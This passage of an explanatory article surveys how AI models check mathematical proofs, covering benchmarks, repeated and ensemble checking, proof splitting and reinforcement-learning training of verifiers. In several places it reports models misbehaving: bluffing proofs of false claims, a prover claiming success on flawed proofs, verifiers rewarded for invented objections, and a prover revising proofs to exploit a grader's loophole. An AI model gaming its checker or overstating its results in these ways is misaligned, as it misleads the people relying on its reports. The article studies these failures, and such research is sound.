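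These figures cover one model and one month. They also record only what the model claimed, so some of its 70 proofs of true statements may be flawed.

The two true statements that the model wrongly rejected and the two false ones it claimed to prove all came from a single question. Each time, the model relied on a well-known theorem from 1996, to which the source paper had just found a counterexample. A model that knows the literature will also repeat the literature's mistakes, and a careful human referee might well have cited the same theorem.

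BrokenArXiv also differs from refereeing because the models see only a claim, not a proof. A polished but flawed proof might make them more willing to believe the claim, or it might give them steps to criticize.

### Problems with no valid answer

If a theorem's hypotheses contradict each other, no object satisfies them, so the theorem has no counterexamples and is vacuously true. For example, "Every prime number divisible by 4 is a perfect square" is true because no prime is divisible by 4. A checker that only looked for counterexamples would not detect the contradiction.

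Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Soohak*, tested whether models notice such faults. While collecting new problems from mathematicians, they rejected some for containing contradictions, lacking an assumption or having no unique answer, and kept 99 of these as a separate test. To get credit, a model has to say that the problem has no well-defined answer as written, or that it is underspecified. A refusal that doesn't engage with the mathematics counts as wrong.

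No model reached 50% on average over three attempts. The open model GLM-5 came closest with 49.5%, followed by GPT-OSS-120B with 43.8%. GPT-5 scored 43.1%, Gemini 3 Pro 41.4%, Claude Opus 4.5 26.6% and Qwen3-235B only 2.7%. GLM-5 solved only 9.6% of the set's hard but valid problems, compared with 30.4% for Gemini 3 Pro.

More computation didn't reliably help either. With more reasoning and longer outputs, the share of hard valid problems that GPT-OSS-120B solved at least once in three attempts rose from 18.5% to 29.7%, but the corresponding share for faulty problems fell from 60.6% to 55.6%. Son and colleagues leave the cause to future work. A model that reasons for longer may find more ways to force an answer.

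These scores date from May 2026 and come from models that preceded GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. Newer models bluff much less on BrokenArXiv, so they may well do better here too. But Son and colleagues' rule rewards the diagnosis itself, and in August GPT-6 Astra still failed to recognise more than half of the false statements.

### Counterexamples to published theorems

In October 2026, MathArena's researchers applied the method to arXiv papers whose theorems nobody had marked as false. They had GPT-6.1 Sol extract the main theorems and search for explicit counterexamples. Tim Gehrunger, one of the researchers, reports the results in *AI reviews are the new normal* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026).

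| Worst problem found | 656 papers, January 2025 to July 2026 | 137 papers, August and September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No counterexample | 35.7% | 60.6% |
| Edge: clear intent, but a gap in the literal statement | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| Minor: an error with a simple repair | 30.5% | 16.1% |
| Major: a central claim needs reworking | 5.9% | 1.5% |

Most of the counterexamples were not serious. In an edge case, a theorem stated for all whole numbers might fail at zero, though the author obviously meant positive numbers. Such an example refutes the theorem as written but not the result a reader would take from it. Someone still has to judge what the author meant, which brings back some of the difficulty of reading a proof.

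The reliability of the percentages depends on how the researchers confirmed the counterexamples. Gehrunger writes that each one was "verified and classified by severity", but doesn't say whether people or models did this, or how many proposed counterexamples failed. An explicit counterexample should be easier to verify than an ordinary objection to a proof, because it either satisfies the hypotheses and breaks the conclusion or doesn't. Verification can still go wrong if the model misreads a definition or leaves out an assumption made earlier in the paper.

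The figures also measure false theorems, not flawed proofs. A paper in the "no counterexample" row may contain a broken proof of a true theorem, or a false theorem whose counterexamples are hard to find. So if the counterexamples hold up, the share of these papers with a serious flaw is at least as high as the figure in the "major" row, and probably higher.

The rate of major errors fell from about 6% to 1.5%, but the lower figure represents only two of 137 papers. If the true rate had stayed at 6%, there would have been only about a 1% chance of finding two or fewer, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. The mix of subjects could still have differed between the periods.

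Gehrunger thinks some authors had probably already run an AI check and fixed what it found. Many colleagues told him they now do this before posting a paper, and that it sometimes catches serious mistakes. He adds that recent papers are partly AI-generated, and that errors in an AI-generated argument may be harder for a model to find. More than a quarter of arXiv papers in August and September acknowledged using AI.

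If authors are fixing their mistakes, the new papers are more reliable. If the remaining mistakes are ones that models tend to miss, the papers only look more reliable, and another check by a similar model would be falsely reassuring. Both explanations could be true. To measure how much of the fall comes from errors that GPT-6.1 Sol misses, one could plant known false theorems in human-written and AI-written papers and compare how often the model refutes them.

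## Repeated checks and checks piece by piece

A model that misses an error on one reading may detect it on another. *Pessimistic aggregation* therefore runs a checker several times and accepts a proof only if every run accepts it.

*Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) compared this rule with majority voting on 300 proofs from IMO-GradingBench. Performance rose steadily with the number of runs under the pessimistic rule but hardly changed under majority voting. The researchers attribute this to models finding the flaw in a hard proof only occasionally, but usually giving sound reasons when they do. If each run has an independent 30% chance of detecting a particular flaw, at least one of seven runs will detect it about 92% of the time, while a majority will detect it only about 13% of the time, which is worse than a single run.

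Valid proofs also have to pass every run. If the runs were independent, a checker that catches half of all flawed proofs in one run would catch 1 − 0.5⁸, or 99.6%, in eight. But if it wrongly rejects 5% of valid proofs in one run, it would reject 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34%, in eight.

In practice, runs are far from independent. Kong and colleagues trained their own checker and measured the effect of eight passes on 94 proofs it had not been trained on.

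| | One pass | Eight passes, if independent | Eight passes, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 77.0% | over 99.9% | 85.0% |
| Pass rate for valid proofs | 81.4% | 19% | 79.4% |

The published rates imply that the test contained 60 flawed proofs and 34 valid ones. Eight passes therefore caught about five more flawed proofs than one pass, and wrongly rejected less than one additional valid proof.

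These figures would fit a checker that never catches 15% of the flawed proofs and catches each of the others on about nine passes in ten. Eight passes would find nearly all the flawed proofs such a checker can find, and eighty would add almost nothing. Because its errors are correlated across passes, the checker also objects to the same few valid proofs each time, so repeating the check rejects few additional ones. With so few proofs, other patterns would fit too, but at least nine of the 60 flawed proofs got through all eight passes.

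Some rejections that were counted as wrongful may also be correct. Huang and colleagues read a sample of models' objections to proofs that human graders had given full marks. Of 20 objections by GPT-5, nine identified a critical error that the graders had missed, nine identified a minor one and two were nonsense. Eight of Gemini 3 Pro's ten objections identified critical errors, but 18 of 20 from the much smaller Qwen3-30B were nonsense. The reviewers could see the objections, which could have made them more likely to agree. Still, the benchmark probably overstates how much pessimism hurts strong models, though not how much it hurts weak ones.

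### Asking several models

Different models might be expected to have different blind spots. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how far this is true for nine models from seven developers. If φ is the average correlation between two judges' mistakes, then k judges carry as much information as

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent ones. The correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth no more than 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

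When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Nine independent judges of the same quality would have been right about 99.99% of the time when they agreed. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of all items, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%.

The judges had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and none of the tasks involved proofs. The "right" answer was the majority view of 100 people. Many of the sentences were ambiguous, so some of the shared mistakes may have been defensible readings. The figure of about two votes may not apply to mathematics, where a step is more often plainly valid or invalid.

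The formula also describes averaged votes, but a second model can instead be used to look for an objection that the first one missed. Najib Idrissi, a mathematician at Université Paris Cité, works in this second way. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, Idrissi (2026) explains that he gives a promising argument to two or three other models, asks them what is wrong with it, and then reads it critically himself. Their objections often save him time, but he doesn't treat their agreement as independent confirmation. Unlike agreement, an objection points to a line that he can check.

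### Asking different questions

Naik and colleagues kept the model the same and varied the prompt. The twelve error-hunting prompts described earlier were too strict for general checking, so they had Claude Code search for a second set, this time to raise balanced accuracy. Claude Code refined the prompts over 30 rounds on 200 proofs, with GPT-OSS-120B as the checker. The researchers then compared the best candidates on 400 other proofs and kept one.

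The resulting ensemble makes twelve calls using eight prompts. A general grading prompt runs five times, and seven specialised prompts run once each. Among other things, the specialised prompts check the proof step by step, whether each conclusion follows from its premises, and whether the proof uses theorems correctly. The ensemble accepts a proof if at least eight calls accept it, so five rejections are enough to reject it.

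A threshold like this can reduce both kinds of mistake. Suppose each call independently flags 60% of flawed proofs and 20% of valid ones. Rejecting a proof when at least five of the twelve calls flag it would then reject 94% of the flawed proofs and only 7% of the valid ones. With a threshold of one flag, the ensemble would reject 93% of the valid proofs. The calls are not independent, so the gains are smaller in practice.

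The gains are still substantial. On ProofBench, the ensemble raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2%, higher than GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored with ordinary prompts. Wrongful acceptances and wrongful rejections both fell. The prompts also worked on models and datasets that Claude Code had not used in its search, so they probably address weaknesses that several models share.

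The share of proofs on which three runs gave the same verdict rose from 76.8% to 92.0%. Voting alone explains part of this increase, since a vote over twelve calls varies less than a single call. Naik and colleagues also credit the narrower questions, which leave the model less room to vary its answers.

### Cutting a proof into pieces

Repeatedly reading a whole proof may also be a poor use of computation. Huang and colleagues' *progressive* method starts with one reading of the whole proof. If the model finds no error, it checks each half separately, then each quarter, and so on down to a minimum length. The process stops at the first error the model reports, so rejecting a proof with obvious errors takes few checks. Three rounds take at most 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 checks.

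On all 1,000 proofs in IMO-GradingBench, three rounds with GPT-5-mini raised the catch rate from about 66% to 82% but lowered the pass rate for valid proofs from 92% to 85%. (The 66% follows from the published Balanced F1.) The researchers also had Gemini 3 Pro revise its solutions to the 2025 IMO until a checker accepted them. It scored 17 points out of 42 and used 1.31 million tokens when the checker read the whole proof twelve times, and it scored 22 and used 0.99 million tokens when the checker used the progressive method. This is weak evidence about accuracy because it was one attempt at six problems, and the score on one of them fell under both methods.

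Splitting a proof by length can separate a claim from its justification. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026), a model instead divides the proof according to its logic. The idea comes from formal languages such as Lean, in which every lemma states exactly what it assumes and what it proves. The paper's format keeps this structure but leaves the mathematics in ordinary language.

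The basic unit is a *module* (P, c, π), where P is a set of premises, c is a conclusion and π is a proof of c. A pseudo-formal proof is a sequence of modules with two graphs that record how they are connected:

- The *dependency graph* has an arrow from one module to another when the proof in the first uses the conclusion of the second. It may not contain a cycle, because a cycle would be a circular argument.
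- The *scope forest* records which modules inherit premises. If a section begins "let S be a vector space", the lemmas inside it inherit that assumption. A module has at most one parent, so it can't inherit conflicting assumptions from two places.

The proof π may use the premises in P, those of the module's ancestors in the scope forest, and the conclusions of the modules it cites. Checking then takes four stages:

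1. A model translates the original proof into modules. Another call compares the translation with the original and sends back any module that claims more or less than the author did.
2. A separate call checks each module. It receives the premises, the conclusion, the proof and the statements of any cited modules, which it takes as true. It has to confirm that the premises of each cited module hold at the point of use.
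3. A *calibrator*, which is another call to the same model, compares the objections with the original proof. It decides which are genuine and whether they are serious enough to count, under a standard of strictness that the user sets.
4. The whole process runs several times, with pessimistic aggregation of the results.

In one example, an attempted solution to Problem 6 of the 2024 IMO proved that a certain set S could not contain both d and −d. A later lemma used this as if it meant that all the nonzero elements of S had the same sign. That doesn't follow, since {1, −2} has elements of both signs but doesn't contain the negative of either. The translation put the proved statement and the lemma's proof side by side in one short check, and the model detected that the lemma needed the stronger claim.

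The format should also work for some incoherent arguments. In the earlier example about primes, one module would conclude that S has positive density, and the next would apply Baire's theorem to it. For competition proofs, Barkallah and colleagues instruct the model to reject a proof that uses a term in two senses, and here both senses of "dense" would have to appear in the same check. But their benchmarks do not separate incoherent arguments from other flawed proofs, so this advantage is untested.

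### What the context-length theorem proves

Barkallah and colleagues support the method with a theorem about how much text each check requires. They call a pseudo-formal proof *good* if two numbers stay fixed as the number of modules n grows: a limit L on the length of each module's premises, conclusion and proof, and a limit D on the depth of the scope forest. For any fixed procedure that checks modules one at a time, in time proportional to the length of what it reads, there is then a transformer (the kind of neural network behind language models) of fixed size that can carry out the procedure on every good proof. It needs a number of calls proportional to n. Each call needs a context no longer than a constant times

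L(L + D + 1),

which does not depend on n.

The argument is mostly counting. A module has at most D ancestors, whose premises the check must include. The module can cite at most L other modules, because each citation takes at least one character of its proof. Each item is at most about L characters long, so the total length stays within the bound. An existing theorem about transformers then shows that a network can carry out the procedure on an input of that size.

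By contrast, a single call that reads the whole proof needs a longer context for a longer proof. Barkallah and colleagues cite evidence that models do worse as their input gets longer, so they expect shorter checks to be more reliable. In their tests on competition proofs, the module checks did not get longer as the proofs did.

The theorem doesn't show that the verdicts are correct, since a procedure that accepted every module would also satisfy it. It also assumes that a faithful translation already exists, and producing one is a large part of the work. In practice, the bound doesn't apply to the translator or the calibrator, because both read the complete proof. A very long proof may therefore still be too long for them to handle, and these two stages determine what the modules contain and which objections count.

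Shorter inputs may not always help much either. In Arkoudas and Batzoglou's logic proofs, described earlier, length alone did little harm when the steps were not deeply nested.

### Results on competition and research proofs

Barkallah and colleagues compared Pseudo-Formalization with having the same model read the proof directly. They measured *recall*, the share of known errors that a method finds, and *precision*, the share of its objections that match a known error.

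On the 200 competition solutions in Hard2Verify, GPT-5.4 mini found around 90% of the incorrect steps after eight runs, both with direct reading and with Pseudo-Formalization. Pseudo-Formalization wrongly flagged 28% fewer steps per solution. When the researchers scored only the verdict on each whole solution, Pseudo-Formalization caught considerably more flawed solutions, but its precision was not consistently higher. A single run of it made about 22 calls and cost roughly nine times as much as one direct reading.

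The researchers built two new benchmarks for research mathematics. One of them, ArxivMathGradingBench, has 100 papers with 109 known errors. They searched arXiv for papers from 2023 to 2025 whose authors had posted a correction mentioning a faulty lemma, theorem or proposition. They used a model to filter the results, checked them by hand, and kept the uncorrected version of each paper. In one revision note, an author explains that the proof of Lemma 5 is wrong, that this affects the main result, and that nobody knows whether the result is true.

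Pseudo-Formalization found more of these errors than direct reading and raised fewer false alarms, but both methods missed roughly 40% after eight runs. Both also reported several problems per paper that matched no known error. Some of these could be real mistakes that the authors never noticed or mentioned, so the false-alarm rate is an upper limit. The recall may be overstated, because a match requires only the right location. If the author corrected Theorem 1, an objection to any step in its proof counts, so a model could get credit for objecting to a sound line near the real error.

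FirstProofGradingBench requires the right reason as well. It comes from First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on unpublished research problems and has mathematicians referee the results. Barkallah and colleagues kept 16 proofs on which the referees agreed, 13 needing major revisions and three essentially flawless. The referees identified 24 distinct errors in their reports.

| One run of GPT-5.5 | Recall | Precision |
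|---|---|---|
| Direct reading | 54% | 76% |
| Pseudo-Formalization | 66% | 77% |

More runs raised the recall of Pseudo-Formalization to 71% and barely changed that of direct reading. These gains are promising, but 66% and 54% of 24 errors are about 16 and 13, so the methods differ by only about three errors. GPT-5.5 also judged whether an objection matched the referees' reasons, and the researchers disagreed with two of the eight Pseudo-Formalization matches they reviewed. If a quarter of all GPT-5.5's matches are wrong, both recall figures are too high, and the true gap between the methods could be smaller or larger.

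### Which parts of the method matter

The researchers also removed parts of the pipeline in turn and repeated the Hard2Verify test. Removing the comparison between the translation and the original lowered performance slightly and cut the cost by about a quarter. Checking the whole translated proof in one call, without separate module checks, still worked better than checking the original directly. Much of the benefit may therefore come from having a model write out the premises and dependencies.

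Small checks were not enough on their own. Another variant showed the model the whole original solution but had it judge one step at a time. This took about as many calls as checking the modules and produced fewer false alarms, but it missed many more errors. It needed six runs, or about 56 calls per solution, to match the recall of one direct reading. Showing the model a step without the rest of the solution was worse still.

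The calibrator was the pipeline's most important stage. Without it, the pipeline did worse than a direct reading, even though it had the same objections. This may be because false objections add up across checks. If each check wrongly objects to a valid module 2% of the time, independently, then a valid proof with ten modules has an 18% chance of at least one false objection, and one with a hundred modules has an 87% chance. A method that makes many small checks therefore needs a way to dismiss bad objections. In this pipeline, the calibrator does that, using another model that reads the whole proof. If it dismisses a correct objection, the pipeline misses an error that a module check had found.

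### Requiring every step to be written out

A checker can also treat each step as unproven until it has written out in full why the step holds. Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, built an agent that works this way. It divides the proof into steps, marks each one "open", and then tries to write a longer derivation of each step that reaches the same conclusion by the same route. The derivation has to list separately what it takes from the proof, what it takes from the literature, and what it treats as routine background.

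The agent marks a step "verified" only if the derivation is complete and every outside result has a proof or a precise source. It marks a step "flawed" only if it can identify a specific fault, such as a false statement or a misapplied theorem, and a second examination confirms the fault. The agent accepts the proof if it has verified every step. It rejects the proof if it confirms a flaw or makes no progress in five consecutive attempts.

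Sun tested the agent on 21 proofs of First Proof problems, 11 of them valid. A checker got credit for a flawed proof only if it rejected the proof and identified a faulty step. The table gives averages over three trials. Codex is OpenAI's coding agent, and Sun's agent runs on the same version of it.

| Checker | Valid proofs accepted (of 11) | Flawed proofs rejected (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, whole proof | 8.3 | 7.7 |
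| Codex 5.4, whole proof | 7.3 | 8 |
| Codex 5.4, one sentence at a time | 9 | 9 |
| Sun's agent | 8 | 10 |

The agent was the only one of the four to reject every flawed proof. All three simpler checkers accepted one of those proofs, by a system called Aletheia, in every trial. Plain sentence-by-sentence checking matched the agent's overall score, judging 18 of the 21 proofs correctly. It accepted one more valid proof and one more flawed proof than the agent, too small a difference to show that the elaborate record-keeping helps. The agent's rejection of all ten flawed proofs is also compatible with a true catch rate as low as about 74%.

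One of the three valid proofs that the agent would not pass concerned a subgroup of a real semisimple Lie group, a kind of continuous symmetry group. Specialists in the area assume that such groups are *linear*, meaning that matrices can represent them faithfully, but the general definition doesn't guarantee this. The agent refused to add the assumption, but accepted the proof once Sun supplied the reference solution and the problem's original conditions.

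The other two were both proofs for one problem about a positive semidefinite matrix. Such a matrix can have zeros on its diagonal, and the agent objected that the proofs inverted diagonal entries that might be zero. The experts had assumed that these entries were positive, as they are for the matrices people typically use in this setting.

All three are wrongful rejections by the experts' labels, but the proofs, read literally, relied on unstated assumptions. An author could answer each objection in a sentence, so a report listing the missing assumptions would be more useful than a rejection. Someone who could not tell a missing convention from a fatal gap would still need an expert to interpret that report.

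First Proof may be compromised as a benchmark because its solutions and expert comments are public. Sun discarded runs whose logs showed that the agent had come across them. Sun also found that Gemini 3.1 Pro judged all 21 proofs correctly when given a single prompt to find "any flaws or nontrivial gaps", and suspects that the model had seen First Proof material in training. If it had, its score is weak evidence that it can check proofs; otherwise, a one-line prompt outperformed the whole procedure.

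### Errors that the splitting adds

Any method that rewrites a proof before checking it can change the proof. The rewritten version may leave out a justification that the author gave, and the checker will then object to a gap that the original doesn't have. Barkallah and colleagues' calibrator is meant largely to catch these false objections. In the First Proof test, it could dismiss an objection only by quoting the passage in the original proof that supplied the missing reasoning.

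The opposite change is more dangerous. A model that translates a flawed proof may fix it in the process, which is silent repair at an earlier stage. Barkallah and colleagues try to prevent this by forbidding the translator to "repair, optimize, strengthen, or silently fix" the argument. If the author asserts a step without justification, the translation must do the same, and may give the module's proof as "None". They also forbid the translator to merge sequential steps, because merging can hide an error that appears only in their order.

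Circular arguments are a particular risk. The dependency graph must not contain a cycle, and the translator has instructions to reorder material so that nothing relies on a later result. A circular proof can't satisfy these rules unless the translator changes it. If the translator keeps to the author's argument, some module will have to use a claim that hasn't been established, and the module check should catch it. If the translator finds another justification for that claim, the translation will no longer contain the error, so the check can't detect it.

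Other errors lie outside every module. If a proof correctly establishes a weaker theorem than the intended one, every module is sound. For the First Proof problems, Barkallah and colleagues added a separate check that compares the translated theorem with the original problem. An omitted case shows up only in the module that combines the cases, and only if that module must include an argument that they cover everything.

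The safeguards against silent repair are themselves calls to a model. On competition proofs, the translator gets at most three attempts, after which the pipeline goes ahead even if the faithfulness check still finds discrepancies. The calibrator can still catch a repaired error there, because it can report errors in the original that the module checks missed. In the First Proof test, it was instructed to rule only on objections already raised, so a repaired error would go unreported unless the earlier comparisons with the original caught the change. To save money, the researchers made only one translation of each First Proof solution and reused it in every run, so an error missing from that translation would be missing from all the runs, however many times the model checked the modules.

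## Training a model to check proofs

Training changes the model itself, unlike repeating runs, improving prompts or splitting a proof into smaller pieces. It usually starts from proofs that experts have judged. The model reads one of these proofs several times, each time writing a rationale and a verdict. A formula compares each response with the experts' judgment and gives it a score, called the *reward*. The training algorithm then makes responses with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. This method, called *reinforcement learning*, improves whatever the formula measures, which may not be the ability to find errors.

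### Rewarding the verdict

The Chinese company DeepSeek published a detailed training method in November 2025. For *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) collected 17,503 competition problems that ask for proofs, had a model attempt them, and had mathematicians score a random sample of the attempts. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound proof with minor errors or omissions got 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error or severe gap got 0.

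The checker sees the problem and the proof but no reference solution. It summarises any issues it finds and gives its own score, s′. If the expert's score is s, the reward is

format × (1 − |s′ − s|),

where "format" is 1 if the response has the required layout and 0 otherwise. For a proof that the expert scored 0, a checker earns 1 by answering 0, half as much by answering 0.5, and nothing by answering 1.

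As long as the rationale is formatted correctly, its content does not affect this reward. Suppose a checker rejects the earlier passage on dominated convergence because "the functions fₙ are not continuous". The functions are continuous, so this objection is false, but it earns the same reward as the correct one.

Rewarding only verdicts can also make training unstable. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ProofVerifier*, point out that random yes-or-no verdicts are right half the time. Responses that repeat themselves, loop or break off abruptly are therefore often rewarded, which makes them more common. In the collapses the researchers inspected, severe degradation often followed within 5 to 10 training steps of the first such responses. They added another model to detect these flaws and cancel the reward. This model doesn't check the mathematics, so a fluent but invented objection can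 still be rewarded.

Response length also caused a problem. Early in training, the models tended to accept proofs, and acceptances were shorter than rejections because they didn't have to explain an error. A standard training formula gives every response the same total weight, so each word counts for more in a short acceptance, and the models learned to accept too readily. When every word had the same weight, the responses became repetitive and grew longer and longer. Yang and colleagues settled on a mixture of the two weightings. Their largest model's accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.4% on 238 proofs labelled by people, 59% of which were valid.

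### Grading the rationale

To discourage invented errors, Shao and colleagues trained a second checker, which they call a meta-verifier, to judge the first one's rationales. Experts again supplied the training data, scoring rationales 0, 0.5 or 1 according to whether the reported issues existed and justified the score. The first checker's reward then became

format × (1 − |s′ − s|) × rationale score.

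Because the terms are multiplied, a correct score with a worthless rationale now earns no reward. The second checker also has an easier task than the first, since it only has to assess a reported error, not find one.

The extra reward raised the average quality of the rationales from 0.85 to 0.96, which made the checker's objections more trustworthy, but the accuracy of its scores stayed the same. The gain in quality may be overstated, because the first checker was trained to score well with the second, which also measured the gain.

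Kong and colleagues graded rationales differently when training their own checker, an adapted version of Intern-S2-Preview-35B. The rewards came from VerifierBench's grading model, which requires an expert's annotation of each proof. They tested each stage of training on the 94 proofs from the earlier eight-pass experiment, about 60 of them flawed. The scores below are percentages based only on verdicts. Each of the last two rows builds on the one above it.

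| Training | Pass rate for valid proofs | Catch rate | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1 | 51.6 | 61.5 |
| Reward for verdicts | 65.5 | 67.3 | 66.4 |
| Reward for rationales as well | 66.1 | 72.1 | 69.0 |
| More expert annotations | 56.8 | 79.8 | 66.4 |
| Repaired proofs | 81.4 | 77.0 | 79.1 |

Rewarding verdicts mostly made the model stricter. It caught more flawed proofs but also rejected more valid ones, so its balanced accuracy rose only from 64% to 66%. Rewarding rationales as well raised the share of flawed proofs it caught by another 4.8 points, but that is only about three proofs, so it is weak evidence that better reasons lead to better verdicts.

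The researchers then added more annotated proofs, bringing the total to about 2,000. They had chosen hard, error-prone ones, so most of the new proofs were flawed, and the model learned to reject proofs too often. To restore the balance, they had models repair flawed proofs using the experts' suggested corrections. About 1,200 repaired proofs passed a check by strong models such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.5, and the researchers added these to the training data as valid.

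This produced the largest gain in the table. The checker accepted about eight more of the 34 valid proofs but missed about two more of the flawed ones. Its balanced F1 was 79.1, compared with 70.6 for GPT-5.5-xhigh on the same proofs. The mix of valid and flawed proofs seems to have mattered more than the choice of reward. Repaired proofs may also be especially useful for training, because a repaired proof can differ from the flawed original only in the incorrect step.

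The test proofs were new to the checker, but it may have trained on other proofs of the same problems. If so, it could have learned where attempts at those problems usually go wrong, which would help less with an unfamiliar theorem.

### Using the checker to train a prover

DeepSeek wanted a checker mainly so that it could train a model to write proofs. The simplest method is to reward a proof with the checker's score. But Shao and colleagues found that when their prover wrote a proof and assessed it in the same response, it tended to claim success even when the separate checker easily found flaws. They therefore rewarded honest self-assessment too:

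reward = format × (0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × self-assessment score).

The self-assessment score is high when the prover's score for its own proof matches the checker's and its reasons for that score are sound. If the checker scores the proof 1, a prover that correctly calls it complete earns the full reward of 1. If the checker scores the proof 0, a prover that admits the failure and explains it well earns 0.24, while one that claims a perfect proof earns nothing. If the checker scores the proof 0.5, a prover that rates it accurately earns up to 0.62, while one that overrates it earns at most 0.50.

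However, all these scores come from the checker, so a flawed proof that it passes can earn the full reward if the prover also labels it correct. Training therefore favours any proof that this checker passes, whether or not it is sound.

A better prover also makes errors that are harder to find, so the checker needs new training examples. To avoid having experts label them all, DeepSeek automated the work:

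1. The checker analyses each new proof many times.
2. Whenever an analysis reports an issue, several further calls assess whether the issue is real, and the majority decides.
3. If enough of the analyses with the lowest score hold up, the proof gets that score.
4. If no reported issue holds up, the proof gets a 1. The remaining proofs are discarded or go to experts.

In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely. The researchers report that its labels agreed well with expert judgments. But if the checker misses an error in every analysis, step 4 labels the proof correct, and the next checker is rewarded for missing the same error. The labels could easily agree well with experts on average and still include a few such errors.

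The finished model can both write and check proofs. For the hardest problems, it started with 64 proofs, checked each one 64 times and used the objections to write better versions. It repeated this until a proof passed all 64 checks, or for up to 16 rounds. According to expert graders, it solved five of the six problems at the 2025 IMO and four of six at the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition, it scored 118 out of 120, compared with a best human score of 90.

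The problems the model fully solved had proofs that passed all 64 checks. On the others, it usually identified the real faults in its own work. This is good evidence that the checking was useful, but it comes from the best proofs in a very large search, so it doesn't show how often the model catches flawed proofs in general.

### What followed DeepSeekMath-V2

Other developers soon built on the method. Nvidia's *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes a model that uses a tenth as many parameters at a time as DeepSeekMath-V2. It scored 72.9 on IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 olympiad-style problems, while DeepSeekMath-V2 scored 78.6 under the same automatic grader.

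*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* largely kept DeepSeek's rewards but dropped the one for self-assessment. The resulting system officially entered the 2026 IMO and scored 30 points out of 42, one above the gold-medal cutoff. Its own checker and a separate jury of models had each estimated about 32 points. Both gave too much credit to the same two proofs, which received one point each from the official graders. The researchers call this a "shared blind spot", the weakness of model juries noted earlier.

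Other work labels proofs without relying on a model's opinion of them. *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) had a model write proofs that paired each sentence with a matching step in Lean, which then checked the formal steps. The researchers labelled the sentences before the first failed step correct and the rest incorrect. This produced 10,634 proofs with about 152,000 labelled steps and no human annotation. The checker trained on these labels reads only the ordinary sentences.

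The checker's reward gives 70% of the weight to the step labels and 30% to the verdict. For a proof with an error, the step score is the share of correct steps that the checker labels correct, multiplied by the share of incorrect steps that it labels incorrect. If steps 5 and 6 of a six-step proof are wrong and the checker flags only step 6, the step score is 1 × ½. With a correct verdict, the total reward is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.65. If a proof has both correct and incorrect steps, a checker that gives them all the same label gets a step score of zero.

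On a test built in the same way, training raised the share of proofs that a model with four billion parameters labelled correctly at every step from 48.2% to 74.7%. The same model trained on PRM800K, an older collection of human step labels, reached 60.3%. In the same October 2026 comparison, four commercial models without this training scored between 71.7% and 80.3%. They were much further ahead on IMO-GradingBench, which people labelled, with balanced accuracies of 80.7% to 85.4% against 66.4% for the small checker. The small checker may therefore have learned some peculiarities of the automatic labels along with the mathematics.

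Those labels are noisy because a formal step can fail even when the sentence it represents is sound. A second model screened for such failures, but when Claude Opus 5 reviewed 60 flagged steps from the two largest remaining categories, it classified 26 as sound. If those classifications are correct, training on these labels partly teaches a checker to reject sound steps.

### Aletheia: generate, check, revise

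A checker can also guide a prover without further training. Google DeepMind's Aletheia consists of a generator that proposes a solution, a verifier that looks for faults, and a reviser that tries to fix them. The loop ends when the verifier approves a solution or the system reaches a set number of attempts. All three parts use the same underlying model, Gemini.

In *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) made checking a separate step because their model missed flaws while writing a solution but recognised them when it saw the finished text without the reasoning that led to it. They suggest that training may encourage models to bluff, or that a long chain of reasoning makes a wrong conclusion look better supported than it is.

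The share of approved solutions that were correct varied greatly between problem sets. On 30 olympiad-style problems, Aletheia returned 29 solutions, with an average score of 98.3%. On an internal set of PhD-level exercises, it answered fewer than 60%, and more than 82% of those answers were correct. In December 2025 the researchers ran it on 700 Erdős problems listed as open, and its verifier passed 212 responses. Mathematicians could definitely judge 200 of these right or wrong, and 137 (68.5%) were fundamentally flawed.

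The model used on the Erdős problems was weaker than the one that produced the other scores. But even with an equally good checker, a larger share of the approved proofs would have been bad, because so few of the candidates were valid. The loop also gives a prover several chances to get a wrong solution past the verifier. Aletheia returned nothing for 488 problems. If it found no correct solution to any of them, it approved a flawed answer to 137 of the 625 problems it failed to solve, or 22%. If it found and rejected some correct solutions, the share would be higher.

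Of the 63 technically correct responses, only 13 answered the question Erdős meant to ask. The other 50 relied on an unintended reading, which often made the problem trivial. A checker that accepts the prover's reading will find nothing wrong with such a proof. Still, the verifier reduced 700 problems to 212 candidates, which saved the mathematicians a lot of work.

### When a prover learns to satisfy the checker

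An imperfect checker becomes less reliable once a prover is optimized to pass it, because the errors that remain are increasingly the ones the checker misses. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (Dang, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happens during revision, even without training. The prover revises a wrong proof in response to each objection until the checker treats the remaining fatal flaw as a minor slip.

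Dang and colleagues' main example is a pipeline by Yichen Huang and Lin Yang that revises proofs until an internal grader approves them. For 28 of 30 hard olympiad-style problems, it produced a solution that got full marks from that grader in five separate calls. Another grader, which had reference solutions, judged most of these solutions completely wrong. Dang and colleagues traced the failure to a loophole in the internal grader's prompt, so the result is partly due to one badly worded instruction. But all five calls used that prompt, so repeating the check didn't reveal the problem.

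To avoid this trap, Dang and colleagues extract the doubtful claims a proof depends on. Fresh runs of the model, without access to the proof, then try to prove each claim and its negation. If a run proves the negation, that is a reason for the prover to abandon the approach instead of polishing it.

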